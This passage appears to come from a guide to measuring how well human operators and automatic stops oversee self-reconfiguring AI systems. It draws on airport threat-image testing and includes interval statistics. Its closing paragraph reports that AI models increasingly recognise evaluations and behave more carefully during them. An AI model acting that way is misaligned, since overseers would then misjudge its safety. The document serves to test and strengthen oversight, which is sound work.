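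Testers should insert faults before any automatic filter, not in the operator's queue. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and that people review about 50 of them after further filtering. Suppose a filter passes on half of all faults and reviewers catch 90% of those they see. A test that put faults straight into the queue would show a 90% catch rate, but the filter and reviewers together would catch only 45%.

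### What airports have learned from false threats

Airport security staff search X-ray images of baggage for bombs, guns and knives, which they almost never find. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts pre-recorded images of such items into the X-rays of 1% to 4% of bags. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat, and a message immediately shows whether it was a projected image. A message also appears when they miss a projected image, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score too low.

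The largest study of these scores, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), analysed about 1.2 million false threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the screeners. A score one standard deviation higher went with almost 50% higher odds of finding the item. But screeners found only 79% of these items, a lower rate than for the false images. The scores are therefore useful for comparing screeners or following them over time, but they overestimate how many real threats screeners would find.

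Unrealistic images may explain part of this gap. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images. About a third had visible flaws or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners may learn to spot the fakes instead of the threats. Operators of a cloud platform could also learn to recognize invented faults, for example if they always appeared on the hour.

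It is less clear how much the false threats improve security. They are meant to counter the prevalence effect by giving screeners something to find. The average score at the airport rose to 90% or more, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or just more familiar with the images. They also had no comparison group working without false threats.

The scores also leave out false alarms. Screeners reject many bags for good reasons unrelated to the test, such as an oversized bottle, and the machines recorded only total rejections. Airports can therefore estimate h but not f. An operator test needs to include harmless changes to measure f.

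Regular testing also means the operator sees more harmful changes. If one in every 100 of the web shop's changes is harmful and the test adds three more, the operator encounters harmful changes about four times as often as before. The measured detection rate h may hold only while testing continues, so a company that tests for a month and then stops should expect detection to fall.

Buser and colleagues advise airports to keep their covert tests, partly because a screener who learns that a bag contains no false threat may wrongly assume it is safe. Operators who get used to tests could similarly mistake a real outage for a drill. They should treat every fault as real until it is over.

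### How many cases are enough

Suppose that operators successfully stop 45 of 60 inserted faults. The best estimate of h is 75%, but chance could easily have moved the result by several faults. A standard formula for the 95% interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed share, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96. With p = 0.75 and n = 60, the interval runs from about 63% to 84%.

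A perfect score also leaves doubt about how many faults operators miss. If they miss a share m of faults, their chance of catching all 60 in the test is (1 − m)^60. This chance falls to 5% when m is 4.9%, so operators with a perfect score could still miss about one fault in 20.

Measuring the rate of needless interventions, f, takes many more cases because such interventions are rarer. If the operator cancels three of 60 harmless changes, f is 5%, with an interval from 1.7% to 14%. For the web shop's original operator, who stops 60% of harmful changes, that interval corresponds to anything from a gain of 0.43 orders per change to a loss of 0.76. This operator breaks even at an f of about 6.1%, and distinguishing 5% from 6.1% would take roughly 1,500 harmless changes. Ordinary shifts can supply them with little extra work, as long as somebody later checks which interventions were needless.

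Harmless changes that look wrong need to be counted separately. Suppose they make up 2% of all harmless changes, and the operator cancels 30% of them but only 2% of the rest. The operator then cancels 2.6% of harmless changes overall (f = 0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.02). A test using only harmless changes that look wrong would put f at 30%.

These intervals assume that the cases are independent. If six operators face ten faults each, one weak operator can account for many of the misses. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between one operator's results, 60 faults give only as much information as about 32 independent ones:

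60 / [1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1] ≈ 32.

The interval for 75% then widens to about 58% to 87%. Judging individuals takes still more cases. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 false threats per screener were enough for a rough comparison, but decisions with consequences for a screener needed more than 200 on average. A team's 60 faults are therefore too few to justify decisions about anyone's job.

### Comparing three arrangements

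The company should run the same cases with the system alone, with the operator, and with a simple automatic stop. For the web shop, the stop could be a rule that reverses any change if errors double within a minute.

The results in the next table are invented. In this example, 100 of every 10,000 changes are harmful, each harmful change that nobody stops leads to 100 lost orders, and each unnecessary intervention leads to ten.

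| Arrangement | Faults stopped out of 60 | Harmless changes cancelled | Orders lost per 10,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 24 | 0% | 6,000 |
| System with operator | 45 | 3% | 5,470 |
| System with automatic stop | 42 | 1% | 3,990 |

The system alone stops 24 faults because its software detects and reverses some of its own mistakes. If the company didn't test the system alone, it might assume that every fault would have done its full damage, with 10,000 orders lost. It would then credit the operator with saving 4,530 orders instead of the actual 530.

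If the company left the automatic stop out of the test, it would correctly conclude that the operator is better than nothing. But it would not discover that the automatic stop, a rule a programmer could write in an afternoon, saves 2,010 orders, almost four times as many as the operator does.

Using the same cases also shows where the results differ. Suppose the operator stopped six faults that the automatic stop missed, while the automatic stop caught three that the operator missed. Nine coin tosses would split at least this unevenly about half the time, so there is no good evidence that the operator detects more. Adding the operator to the automatic stop would also lose more orders than it saved in this example. The six extra faults correspond to 1,000 orders saved per 10,000 changes, while the operator's needless interventions lose 2,970. The operator would have to be much more selective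 about when to intervene for the addition to be worthwhile.

Wang and colleagues offer some evidence that a simple stopping rule can catch as many errors as human review. They estimated that a rule for ending stalled or repetitive work could have caught the error in 38 of their 95 failed agent runs, compared with 31 for human review, but they tested neither safeguard.

If the overseer only accepts or rejects finished work, the company can record the system's output once and reuse it to test all three arrangements. But if an operator can intervene during a run, each arrangement needs its own live run from the same starting point, because an intervention affects what the system does next and may lead it to reconfigure itself again.

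### Measuring how much human review a system needs

A company may want to know how much human review a system needs to be reliable enough. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to calculate this. They tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system stated its confidence in its answer. Answers below a chosen confidence level would go to a person, and the rest would be accepted without review.

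If the system keeps a share c of the cases and gets a share a of those right, and reviewers get a share r of the others right, overall reliability is

ca + (1 − c)r.

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to meet a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed humans to review 39.2% of cases, and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. Chatrath and colleagues' figures imply that it was right on about 84% of the answers it didn't send for review, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

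Each confidence level was chosen using half of the cases and tested on the other half. To pass, a system needed a lower 95% confidence bound of at least 76%. One system, GLM-5.2, reached an estimated 76.2% with review of only 10.9% of cases, but it failed because its lower bound was 72.5%. An operator test can use the same rule by requiring the lower bound on the net benefit to be positive.

The main weakness of this test is that it had no human reviewers. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that people would get 90% of the referred cases right. GPT-5.4 would still pass if reviewers got only 80.5% right, and Sonnet 5 if they got only 67.7% right. But referred cases are probably harder than average, and the physicians in the heart-sound experiment were right only 58% of the time when the AI's advice was always wrong. A company should measure its own reviewers' accuracy before relying on such figures.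 The share of cases sent for review also depends on which confidence levels a system happens to use, so comparing systems at a single target is only approximate.

### When a result expires

Chatrath and colleagues also explain what to redo when something changes. New assumptions, such as a different reliability target, require only a new calculation. A new definition of success requires rescoring the old records, if they contain enough detail. Changes to the AI, its tools or the kind of work it does require new runs. The next table extends these rules to operators of self-reconfiguring systems.

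| What has changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The estimated harm of an outage or the share of harmful changes | The calculation |
| The definition of a harmful change | The scoring |
| The configuration, within the range already tested | Nothing |
| The configuration, to one outside that range | The test in that configuration |
| The effect of a control, or what a display or alert shows | The runs with an operator |
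| The AI model, or the software that plans changes | The whole test |
| The operators, their shifts or their workload | The runs with an operator |

The test should cover several configurations from the start, or its result will no longer apply once the system reconfigures itself. Even if the system stays the same, operators' skills fade and they learn to recognise the test faults, so a smaller test every few months is sensible.

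An AI agent that rewrites its own tools may move outside the tested range every day. Inserting a few faults regularly, as at airports, suits it better than one large test, but a running average of the detection rate reacts slowly. Suppose a company inserts five faults a week and averages the results over 12 weeks. If detection suddenly drops from 75% to 25%, the average will fall only to about 71% after the first week. The company should therefore restart the count after any major change.

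### Warning signs between tests

Some signs of trouble appear in ordinary records:

- **Near-total approval.** This is most worrying if the rate stays the same when the system starts making more mistakes.
- **Reviews too short for the material.** In an example that Passi and Singh cite, five AI agents exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Reading them would take about half an hour at 240 words a minute, so nobody who approved the work after two minutes had read them all.
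- **Review times that don't vary.** A major change should take longer to review than a minor one.
- **Growing queues.** Operators may start to hurry before customers notice any delay.
- **Workarounds.** People may share logins, approve changes in batches or switch off requests for permission.
- **Wrong answers about the configuration.** An operator who names last week's configuration is probably judging changes against it.

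A high approval rate can also mean that the system is working well, so these signs don't prove that oversight has failed, but they are a reason to run the next test sooner.

### What inserted faults leave out

Testers can insert only faults that somebody has thought of. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list all the possible actions and failures of an AI agent in advance, because its makers designed it to work without step-by-step instructions. Operators who stop 75% of inserted faults may therefore stop a far smaller share of real ones. The automatic stop is also least likely to catch the faults that nobody foresaw, so a test may miss the cases where a person is most useful.

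A company can reduce this problem by taking test faults from past incidents, including those at other companies, and by asking outsiders to invent some. It should also separately count real faults discovered later and check whether the operator had a chance to stop them. If operators stopped 75% of the inserted faults but only three of the last 12 real ones, the company should trust the 25% rate for real faults more, even though its confidence interval runs from about 9% to 53%.

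Inserting one fault at a time makes scoring easy, but serious outages often involve several, as Amazon's did in 2025. A few longer exercises with combined faults can show how a team copes, though they will be too few to give a reliable percentage.

Pistillo and colleagues note that AI models are increasingly able to recognise an evaluation and behave differently during it. If an agent is careful only during the test, the system would seem safer without an operator than it is, and the operator would seem less necessary.
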